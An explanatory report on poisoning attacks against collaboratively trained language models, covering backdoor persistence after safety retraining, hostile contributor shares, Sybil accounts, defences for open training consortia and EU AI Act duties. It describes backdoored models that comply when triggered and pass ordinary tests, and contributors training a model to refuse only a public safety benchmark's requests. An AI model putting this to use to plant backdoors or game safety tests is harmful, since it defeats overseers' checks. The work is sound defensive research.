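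Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour needed far fewer examples. Souly's group took versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that answered in German after a trigger, and trained them on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. In a smaller model, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. The press account cited earlier describes these as examples of ignoring the trigger, but the paper describes only German questions with English answers. So the repair apparently didn't require knowing the trigger, but it did require knowing what the trigger made the model do, and a real coordinator would know neither.

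Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test realistic post-training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three coding models a backdoor that made an agent send away a file of credentials when it met a trigger. Then they trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps on successful coding work followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that the attacker had hardened to survive such training. The basic backdoor worked every time before the clean training. The table shows its success rate afterwards, in percent.

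| Model size | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so the small changes during reinforcement learning could easily be chance. That stage seems to have had little effect on the surviving backdoors. Even a 7% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since ten attempts, if independent, give about a 52% chance of at least one success. Hardening didn't reduce the 7-billion-weight model's performance, as both versions ended up solving 9% of a standard set of coding tasks.

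This attacker supplied the entire model, whereas a hostile contributor in federated averaging has its changes averaged with everyone else's. The clean training was also ordinary coding work and wasn't meant as a repair. But the backdoor Ersoy's group planted from one stage of a pipeline survived a deliberate but gentle realignment, and the one Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived several stages of clean training.

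### When the score recovers but the behaviour remains

A backdoored model can have a safety rate close to 100% before the repair, so a high rate afterwards is not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

A milder version of this problem can arise without a deliberate trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The malicious answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions. They were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for a format resembling the code, though still only 0.41% of answers. An ordinary test wouldn't include such prompts, so it would miss most of the remaining problem.

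The gap was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in one training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers 22% of the time in the code-like format and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. Joint training is closer to this mixture than to a later repair, because honest and hostile contributors train the model over the same rounds. Some of the damage may therefore be hard to see even before the coordinator begins repairs. Ye's and Li's groups tested their repaired models on standard lists of harmful requests, so it is unclear how the models would answer requests that closely resemble the attackers' data.

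Hidden damage can also make a later attack easier, as the two-stage attack by Sanderson's group showed. A repair might even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can help a model link an unwanted behaviour to its trigger, and refusals without the trigger could in principle provide the same contrast. However, Clarke's group mixed the clean data with the poison from the start, and nobody seems to have tested whether clean data can do this when added later.

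Some newer methods are meant to remove the backdoor itself. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then trains the model to forget the planted one. Across 115 experiments, the planting step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest.

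The same work suggests that cleaning up after several attackers with separate triggers may be harder than cleaning up after one. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the defensive fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the triggers and removed that backdoor, 52 of the 60 others disappeared with it.

Researchers can count the remaining backdoors because they planted them and know the triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors by editing a model's weights, uses this knowledge to test several removal methods. One method inserts the trigger into every training prompt, so a coordinator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use it.

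### Which premises hold

Li and colleagues assume that the coordinator is honest, and their argument depends on this. A dishonest coordinator could skip the repair or release a different model. A network without a coordinator would have to appoint someone to do the repair. The coordinator also needs good repair data. In Ye's experiments, the best data required a second model that the coordinator could trust.

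Even an honest coordinator repairs only the copy it releases. In federated fine-tuning, contributors receive the shared model in each round they join, so a hostile one can keep an unrepaired version. Anyone who can fine-tune the released model may also be able to undo the repair, since Qi's group removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten harmful examples.

| Premise | Open loss of safety | Backdoors |
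|---|---|---|
| The damage is visible | Mostly, in an ordinary test | No, unless the tester happens to use the trigger |
| Further training removes it | Largely, within a few hundred steps on suitable data | Sometimes almost completely, sometimes hardly at all |
| The model stays useful | Mostly, if the repair data includes ordinary tasks | Uncertain, because the coordinator can't tell how much training is enough |
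| The coordinator is honest and able | Necessary, and protects only the released copy | Necessary, but not enough without a way to find the backdoor |

The repair argument is therefore fairly strong when the loss of safety is visible, at least at the hostile shares tested. All of Ye's repairs of attacked models followed a 30% hostile share, and Li's followed three attackers among 12 active contributors. No published experiment seems to repeat the same repair after different hostile shares, which would directly test whether the number of attackers stops mattering. The argument fails for backdoors because the damage is hidden. A coordinator could do all the recommended training and still release a model that obeys a single contributor's trigger.

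## How many hostile contributors a real project should expect

Most of the experiments described so far made between 10% and 50% of the contributors hostile. Whether an attacker could reach that share in practice depends mainly on how big the project is and whom it lets in. An attacker would need hundreds of millions of phones to control a quarter of a popular keyboard app's users, but a single hostile member of a ten-hospital consortium is already 10% of the contributors.

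### The case that attackers are rare

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that poisoning research makes unrealistic assumptions about attackers. Earlier work on attacks meant to lower accuracy had assumed that 20% to 50% of contributors were hostile. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard learns to predict words through federated learning. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million hostile phones.

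An attacker who wants to alter updates directly has to control the phones, either by buying them at about $25 each and removing their protections, renting an undetected botnet, or getting malicious code into a popular app. The attacker must then evade security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of contributors, but would probably control the coordinator's server too, and so wouldn't need hostile contributors.

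Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum share of hostile users at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from a count of real attackers. At $25 per phone, the hardware for 0.01% of a billion users would cost $2.5 million, and the hardware for 20% would cost $5 billion.

They tested these shares on three classifiers with plain averaging. The table shows accuracy in percent.

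| Task | No attack | 0.1% of contributors poison their data | 0.01% alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(These figures are approximate. Elsewhere the paper gives the losses on handwriting as about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.)

Simple defences almost eliminated the losses. Norm-bounding, which shrinks any update above a fixed size, kept them below one point at realistic shares of hostile contributors, and usually even at 1%. It worked as well as more elaborate rules such as Multi-Krum. Limiting how much data each contributor may use was also very effective against data poisoning.

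Random sampling explains much of this. In the handwriting experiment, the coordinator drew 50 of 34,000 contributors in each of 500 rounds. If 0.1% of contributors were attackers, only about 24 of those rounds would include any, and usually just one among the 50 drawn.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are even less worried about federations of banks or hospitals. Professionals maintain the members' software, and members who colluded would risk breaching their contracts. A member that hacked another would risk criminal charges. In the researchers' experiment with 50 institutions, data poisoning had no effect. But the attackers were customers whose data the institutions had collected, so the experiment doesn't show what a hostile institution could do.

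### Why language models are a harder case

The argument about cost is convincing for very large federations, whatever kind of model they train. The results on harm are harder to apply to language models, because the attacks were designed to make small classifiers less accurate, not to plant backdoors or remove refusals.

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat backdoors as a different problem. They note in their appendix that mislabelling data is enough to plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although mislabelling barely affects overall accuracy. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, a tiny share of a huge group of contributors may be able to supply them.

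Their measure of harm also suits attacks on accuracy better than backdoors. They compare the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without an attack. A coordinator can obtain that best accuracy by testing each round's model and keeping the most accurate one, but it can't pick the model with the weakest backdoor because it doesn't know the trigger.

Group size may matter most. A ten-member consortium can't have a hostile share of 0.1%, because a single hostile member is already 10% of the group. For a group this small, the chance that at least one member is hostile is more useful than the share. If each member independently has a probability q of being hostile, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^m for a group of m members.

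| Members | Chance of at least one if q = 0.1% | Chance of at least one if q = 1% | Hostile share if there is exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 0.1% |

If 0.1% of all potential members are hostile, about ten of every 1,000 ten-member consortia will have a hostile member. Experiments with a 10% hostile share are realistic for those ten, and a share that size lowered Llama 2's safety score by about 24 points in Ye's experiment. The calculation assumes that members turn hostile independently, which would be wrong if, for example, one attacker broke into software that several of them used.

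### One person, many accounts

These shares assume that each account belongs to a different person. If registration is free, one person can open many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. With h honest accounts, an attacker who wants a share s of all accounts needs to open s × h/(1 − s). Against 100 honest accounts, the attacker needs 25 accounts for a 20% share and 100 for a 50% share.

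Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that real systems already prevent attackers from running millions of fake accounts. They say a provider that can't do this should improve its security checks before it deploys federated learning. That is sensible advice for a phone company, but some language model projects make open registration a central feature.

For such a project, a large hostile share is more plausible. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake account for every five genuine ones, or a sixth of the total. An attacker might open that many free accounts in an afternoon, while breaking into that many phones would be very expensive.

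Fake accounts also undermine the defences from earlier sections. A robust rule with a breakdown point of one half tolerates a hostile minority of accounts, but one person can create enough accounts to hold the majority. Similarly, a limit of 50 examples per contributor lets someone who registers five times submit 250.

### What admission costs an attacker

| Admission method | Attacker's cost per extra account | Main weakness |
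|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Almost nothing, unless the work itself is expensive | The project can't tell accounts from people |
| Deposit of money | Tying up the deposit, and losing it if caught | An undetected attacker gets the money back |
| Verified institutions | Infiltrating or breaking into another organisation, with the risk of prosecution | Groups are small, so one bad member has a large share |
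| Invitation | Gaining the trust of whoever sends the invitations | An invited member may have poisoned data without knowing it |

How well a deposit deters an attacker depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a project with 100 honest accounts requires a $10,000 deposit for each account. An attacker who wants 20% of all accounts needs 25 of them and must deposit $250,000. If the chance of losing it all is 5%, the expected loss is $12,500, plus whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. At a 90% chance, the expected loss is $225,000. Because backdoors are hard to detect, the lower figure may be more realistic. If the attack needs only one account, the expected loss at 5% falls to $500, while every honest contributor must still deposit $10,000.

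Admitting only verified institutions or invited members makes extra identities much harder to get, but neither method prevents attackers from hacking a trusted member's computers. A project could combine methods, for instance by letting anyone supply computing power but accepting training data only from verified institutions.

### Templar: open registration, expensive hardware

Templar trained two language models on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which has 1.2 billion weights. Anyone could join without approval or identification. Each contributor trained a copy of the model and submitted an update. A validator scored the updates, and those from the 15 top-scoring contributors were averaged with equal weight.

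Two rules make extra accounts less attractive. First, each account must train on its own assigned data. The validator tests whether an update improves the model more on that data than on other data, which should expose someone who submits the same update from several accounts. Second, an account's reward grows with the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power and the lowest score were zero, one account with ten GPUs would earn 100 units, while ten accounts with one GPU each would earn ten units in total.

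The squared reward discourages people who want money. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor cares more about how many of their accounts are included in the average, where each selected account has the same weight regardless of how many GPUs it uses.

Those places were expensive in the second model, Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Templar expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are high-end data-centre GPUs. On average, 24.4 accounts were active at a time and the validator selected 16.9 of them. Each selected account therefore had about 6% of the weight, roughly 600 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who alter their updates.

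The published settings imply about 80 days of training. If a GPU rents for $4 an hour (an assumption, since prices vary), holding one place for the whole run would cost about $62,000. Holding four places, which carry almost a quarter of the weight, would cost about $250,000. That is a serious barrier for a prankster but not for a criminal group or a government. The attacker might also recover some of the money, because the network pays for updates that improve the model. The total could be lower still if planting a backdoor takes only part of the run.

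At least 70 account numbers took part in the training. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an account number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also hold several account numbers, which is the Sybil problem, so the number of people might be lower than 70. No one can tell from the project's own records how many people trained its model.

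The validators do have to put tokens at risk. In the first run, the validator with the most at stake supplied the list of selected contributors, so it was effectively the coordinator. After pretraining Covenant-72B, Lidin's team did the fine-tuning for the chat version themselves, so outside contributors weren't involved in the stage where a model usually learns to refuse. A separate Bittensor network, Gradients, also fine-tuned the model, according to TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model*.

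These arrangements may not last. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor in April 2026 over governance. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger run on the same part of the network, without the people who originally built that part.

Some distributed projects are less open. Lidin and colleagues list INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience as runs that admitted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 participating computers or clusters, and Psyche Consilience is a model with 40 billion weights.

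### INTELLECT-2 and FlexOlmo

In INTELLECT-2, outsiders generate answers and trusted computers do the training. Its developer, Prime Intellect, says the project is open to "anyone in the world" with suitable hardware. Consumer graphics cards are enough, so an extra account costs far less than in Covenant-72B. A new computer needs an invitation to join, but the system sends one automatically after checking the hardware. Jaghouar and colleagues say the invitation step is meant to prevent attempts to overload the network, and it doesn't involve vetting the owner.

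The formula assigns questions using the account's address, so someone with many addresses gets many sets of questions. If addresses are easy to get, the formula does much less to restrict which questions a contributor can answer.

FlexOlmo, from the research institute Ai2, gives each participant much more control. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to some of several sub-networks called experts. The paper *FlexOLMo* describes how data owners train their own experts on private data and the developers combine them without further joint training. So honest updates don't dilute a hostile expert, although the router may send it only part of the text.

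However, the developers can remove an expert without retraining the model. Federated averaging has no equivalent, because later training builds on every earlier update. Ai2 (2025) presents removal as a way for data owners to withdraw, and names health care, government and academia as likely users. Removal could also help after an attack, because a FlexOlmo coordinator who suspects one member could switch off that member's expert and compare the model's answers with and without it. The coordinator would still need a reason to suspect that member, and a test for a backdoor would have to include the trigger.

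### Checking the work and checking the content

Open projects check contributions mainly to stop people from collecting rewards for work they didn't do. A contributor who trains on poisoned data can pass a computation check, which tests whether they did the assigned work correctly, but fail a content check, which tests whether the result would teach the model something harmful.

INTELLECT-2 mainly checks contributors' computation. Confirming that a contributor used the right weights is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. Other checks catch answers that stop too early or that a smaller model probably wrote. The check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe for reported rewards is whether they fall within permitted bounds, so a false reward within those bounds would pass.

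Still, computation checks can provide some protection against harmful content if the project fixes every input. If a contributor must use the shared model, an assigned question and unbiased random sampling of words, the answer will be one the shared model could have given, so the contributor has little room to add anything. This doesn't work when contributors bring their own data, as in FlexOlmo and most federated fine-tuning, because even a perfect proof of correct training doesn't show that the data was harmless.

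Templar's scoring is somewhere in between. The validator measures whether an update improves the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so an update that made the model worse would score badly. But an update could improve those predictions and also plant a backdoor, since the test text would almost never contain the trigger. Contributors may also train on more data than Templar assigns, which Lidin and colleagues consider useful competition. They scale updates so that no contributor can dominate by sending a very large one, but acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape detection.

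The monitoring system that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested for pipeline training also checks computation. They note that it assumes honest workers hold the first and last layers, so a project that used it would have to reserve those layers for people it trusts.

Content checks, such as the judge model that Blagoev and colleagues tried, are less common and can reject many good answers.

Neither of the two papers on Templar's runs reports a contributor who tried to plant a backdoor or weaken a model's safety. In most of the bad-faith behaviour they describe, contributors were trying to get paid for less work, for example by copying someone else's update. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF* also mentions unpredictable behaviour among Templar's early contributors. But a carefully made backdoor could have passed Templar's checks, so the lack of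 reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody tried.

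## Rules for open training consortia

A consortium can turn what researchers know about poisoning into membership rules. The simplest one limits how much each member may contribute.

### A limit on each member's examples

Suppose T poisoned examples are enough for a backdoor, and the group wants to withstand k hostile members. If each member may add at most N examples, the hostile ones can supply kN between them. The limit therefore has to keep kN below T:

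N < T/k.

With T = 250 and k = 5, each member may add at most 49 examples, so five hostile members can supply only 245.

This limit would exclude a lot of useful data. Ye's and Tao's groups trained on 5,000 examples from ten contributors. Under the limit, ten members could supply only 490, and reaching 5,000 would take 103 members.

Recruiting more members helps if the number of attackers stays the same, but not if attackers make up a fixed share s of everyone who joins. A group of m members then has k = s × m attackers, and its total data has to stay below m × T/k = T/s. With T = 250 and s = 20%, the limit is 1,250 examples for a group of any size.

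| Members | Hostile members to withstand | Limit per member | Most data the group can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 49 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 49 | 49,000 |
| 10 | 2 (20%) | 124 | 1,240 |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 12 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1 | 1,000 |

The limit also depends on T, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, which nobody knows for their own project. In experiments by Souly's group, 250 documents worked and 100 failed, so the minimum for that attack lies between the two. A cautious group would start from 100 and allow each member 20 examples. Even that might be too generous, since Sanderson's group planted a backdoor with 90 examples, which two members with 49 each could supply. The attacker chooses the behaviour, so the group needs to use the smallest T for any behaviour it worries about.

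If identities are easy to create, one person can get around the rule by registering as several members. The rule is also hard to enforce in federated fine-tuning, where the coordinator never sees the data, so a member could report 49 examples and train on 5,000. The coordinator can instead give everyone equal weight and shrink oversized updates, but this limits influence per round without capping the number of poisoned examples.

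A uniform limit does almost nothing to prevent open loss of safety, because it cuts the honest members' refusals along with the attackers' harmful answers and leaves the ratio between them the same. The coordinator could correct the ratio by supplying refusals itself. To keep harmful answers below 5% of all responses to harmful requests, it would need more than 19 refusals for each harmful answer, or about 4,700 to outweigh five hostile members with 49 examples each. That is feasible, but so many refusals could make the model refuse harmless requests too.

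For poisoning in general, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, similarly suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. The agencies add that this works only if there are few poisoned examples. Later results from Souly's and Clarke's groups make it doubtful that this works for backdoors even then, so a consortium shouldn't rely on this part of the guidance.

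### Who takes part in a round, and from when

A coordinator can cancel any round in which too few members take part. With equal weights, a minimum of n contributors limits a lone attacker to 1/n of the weight in each round. It also makes hostile majorities rarer, which matters because robust averaging fails against them. If 10% of a very large group is hostile, the chance of at least one hostile majority in 100 rounds is 94% with three contributors per round, 3% with 11, and about 0.01% with 21. If 20% is hostile, the chance is still 69% with 11 and 9% with 21. A ten-member consortium can avoid the risk of drawing a hostile majority by chance if it requires all ten members to take part in every round.

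The rule doesn't stop a patient attacker, whose average weight over the whole run stays the same. Limiting how many rounds each member may join could help more. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that most backdoors planted through altered updates fade unless the hostile contributors keep taking part. But it also reports that an attacker can make a backdoor last longer by hiding it in the parameters the model uses least. An overt loss of safety may not fade at all, as in Li's experiment.

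During a trial period, the coordinator scores a newcomer's updates but leaves them out of the average. This mainly addresses throwaway accounts and crude sabotage. In a run like Covenant-72B, with GPUs at $4 an hour, a 16-day trial would cost an attacker about $12,000 per account before any update counted. Honest newcomers would pay the same, unless the project paid them for work it didn't use.

Trials might have helped in some of the real poisoning cases NIST lists. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A delay would at least have given Microsoft time to review what Tay was about to learn.

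But an attacker who knows about the trial can behave well until it ends, so the coordinator has to keep checking afterwards. It should also be careful about which changes it treats as suspicious. The NSA and its partners advise that gradual changes in a deployed model's performance more likely come from natural changes in its input data, and abrupt ones from an attack. But in training, gradual changes may be more dangerous. The pipeline backdoor that Ersoy's group added bit by bit survived realignment, while the one they added all at once didn't.

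### Records of origin

The same guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from, with every later change signed by the person who made it. It also recommends that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

These measures are most useful against poison that honest members pass on. Some public datasets are lists of links to other people's websites. When a site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content, and the agencies say this can cost as little as $60 for one large image dataset. A member who checks the hashes would discard the replaced files. A shared record would also show that six apparently unrelated members had all used the same dataset. A coordinator who looks at each member separately would miss this.

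A hostile member can sign the poisoned data it contributes. In federated fine-tuning, it can also record the hash of a clean dataset and train on another one, and nobody would know without an on-site inspection. The record still makes it easier to assign blame later. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on the finished model back to the training examples responsible, but someone has to notice the attack first, and the data has to be available.

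For federated learning, the agencies recommend secure multi-party computation. This protects privacy but, like secure aggregation, may prevent the coordinator from tracing a bad change to the member who sent it.

### Safety tests that members can't see

Contributors in federated fine-tuning regularly receive the shared model and can test it on AdvBench as easily as the coordinator can. A hostile contributor could therefore train the model to refuse AdvBench's 520 requests and comply with others. A private list of requests prevents this, provided the coordinator doesn't publish a score after every round. Contributors could use those scores to work out what's on the list by trial and error.

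The list of test requests has to be long enough to reveal a small drop in the safety rate. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is about 4 points with 50 requests and 1.3 points with 500, so only the longer list can detect a five-point drop fairly reliably. The coordinator should run the test before the final repair as well as after, because the repair removes the visible signs of an attack.

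Hidden tests can detect a loss of safety that appears without a trigger, but they miss most backdoors. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it. NIST describes programs that inspect a model's weights for signs of a backdoor, but one of the main methods requires training thousands of other models first. Most of this research also concerns image classifiers.

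Because the test is secret, members also have to trust the coordinator's results. The coordinator could publish a hash of the test before training and the test itself after the model's release, so anyone could confirm that the coordinator hadn't swapped it for an easier one. The project would then write a new test for the next model.

### Repair and removal

A named organisation should carry out the final realignment after the last outside contribution. Realignment works far better against visible loss of safety than against backdoors, and it does not protect against a dishonest coordinator. A consortium can reduce that risk by having a second member repeat the tests on the exact file it is about to release.

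The right to remove a member is of little use unless the project can also remove that member's influence on the model. Because later training builds on every earlier update, the coordinator has to return to the last version saved before the member joined and repeat the subsequent training without that member's updates.

The work needed to remove a member depends on the size of the group. With ten contributors, three of them drawn per round, a given member first takes part in round three or four on average, so removing that member means repeating nearly the whole run of 100 rounds. With 100 contributors, members who take part at all first do so around round 28 on average, leaving about 73 rounds to repeat. The files needed for this are small for LoRA adapters. At two bytes per weight, all 300 updates from a run with Llama 3.1 would take up about 2 gigabytes. The coordinator would have to guard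 these updates, though, because they could reveal something about members' private data.

Dividing the members into separate groups reduces the retraining needed to remove one. If 100 members train ten adapters in groups of ten, removing one member means retraining only one adapter. NIST lists a defence that uses this kind of grouping, called Deep Partition Aggregation, in which the separately trained models vote on each answer. One attacker can then corrupt only one vote in ten. But voting on a paragraph is much harder than voting on a label such as "cat", and running ten adapters takes about ten times as much computation as running one. An attacker also has a tenth of the weight in its own group's adapter, rather than a hundredth of the weight in a single shared one.

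Removal addresses an attack that somebody has already discovered. It can't recall copies of the model that people have downloaded.

### Who answers for the model

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", roughly the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

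The duties depend mostly on how much computation the training took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| What the consortium does | Provider | Duties most relevant to poisoning | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes an existing model with at most a third of its original training compute | Usually nobody in the consortium | None under the rules for general-purpose models | – |
| Trains a new general-purpose model, above about 10²³ FLOP | Usually the coordinator | Documentation of training and testing, and a public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
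| Trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Usually the coordinator | Also risk assessment, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| Supplies a model for a high-risk system | Whoever provides the system | Measures against data poisoning, and written agreements with suppliers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Covenant-72B is almost certainly in at least the second row. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight per token, so a model with 72 billion weights reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 230 billion tokens, or only about three tokens per weight.

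Most federated fine-tuning belongs in the first row. Ye's setup uses 48,000 training examples, counting repeats. If each has 500 tokens and the model has 8 billion weights, the run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. When a project doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission's threshold for ordinary models is a third of 10²³ FLOP, nearly 30,000 times as much. Yet a run of this size was enough to remove most of a model's safety. The Commission's underlying criterion is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is only an indicator of that, and a poor one for poisoning.

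A consortium in the second row that releases its weights under a free licence, without charging for the model, doesn't have to produce the technical documentation. It still has to publish the summary of its training data. The Commission reasons that open release already provides transparency, but published weights reveal very little about who poisoned them.

Article 15 of the Act explicitly requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but it covers only high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring software. Its wording doesn't fit a consortium well. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", whereas a hostile member has permission to take part. It also describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training", and it is unclear whether a contributor's update counts as one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial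 Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, also finds shortcomings in these provisions when comparing them with machine learning research.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the amendment also let authorities fine companies that break this rule. Under Recital 88, these suppliers include those who help with training and retraining. A hospital that sends updates to a consortium could be such a supplier or part of the provider. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*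 (2026), from a Brussels think tank, observes that real supply chains are often more complicated than the roles in the Act.

The Commission's guidelines don't cover who is liable if a backdoor harms someone. A consortium should settle this among its members before training starts. Their agreement could name the organisation that releases the model, assign the cost of retraining, and require members to report break-ins. It can't settle what outsiders may claim, and it is hard to enforce against a member whose identity is unknown.

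### Open or restricted entry

Nearly all of these rules work better when a project knows its members and someone can exclude them. That is an argument for restricted entry and a strong coordinator, and many people who build open projects would reject it.

Supporters of open training consortia mainly want to spread control over AI more widely. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that control over chips, cloud services and data keeps AI development in few hands, and that networks of smaller participants could train capable models without them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan add that people might contribute conversations or sensor recordings that they would never give to a large company. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad. The resulting models might suit local needs better.

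Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no coordinator may have no obvious point of accountability and no way to shut a model down, though they take no side on whether decentralising AI is good overall. As of July 2025, no training project was fully decentralised, though some had that goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same shutdown problem. It also cites Mueller, who argues that governing AI computing in general would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. If Mueller is right, governments can't simply forbid open training, so the rules projects adopt voluntarily matter more.

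A strong coordinator has its own weakness, because anyone who bribes it, hacks it or legally takes it over can change the model without recruiting a single contributor. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns that poisoned model checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Since a coordinator sends checkpoints to every member, a compromised one could expose them all to this attack.

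Much of the disagreement depends on whether outside scrutiny can find poison, and it can find only some kinds. Outsiders can read published code, inspect public training data and check a log of who contributed what, but they can't see a backdoor by looking at billions of weights or inspect data that never leaves its owner. The more a project relies on private data, the less outsiders can scrutinise it, so two of the advantages of openness conflict. Diverse data also makes honest updates differ more, which makes hostile ones harder to pick out.

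The case for restricted entry seems stronger for attacks through training data, at least while nobody can reliably test for backdoors. But a project can restrict who changes the model and still let anyone inspect its code, logs and test results. It can also divide the coordinator's power, for example by requiring three of five independent members to sign each release. If each member has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that attackers control three or more is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single coordinator. This protects against a corrupt or hacked coordinator, but it wouldn't stop honest members from approving a backdoored model that had passed all their tests.
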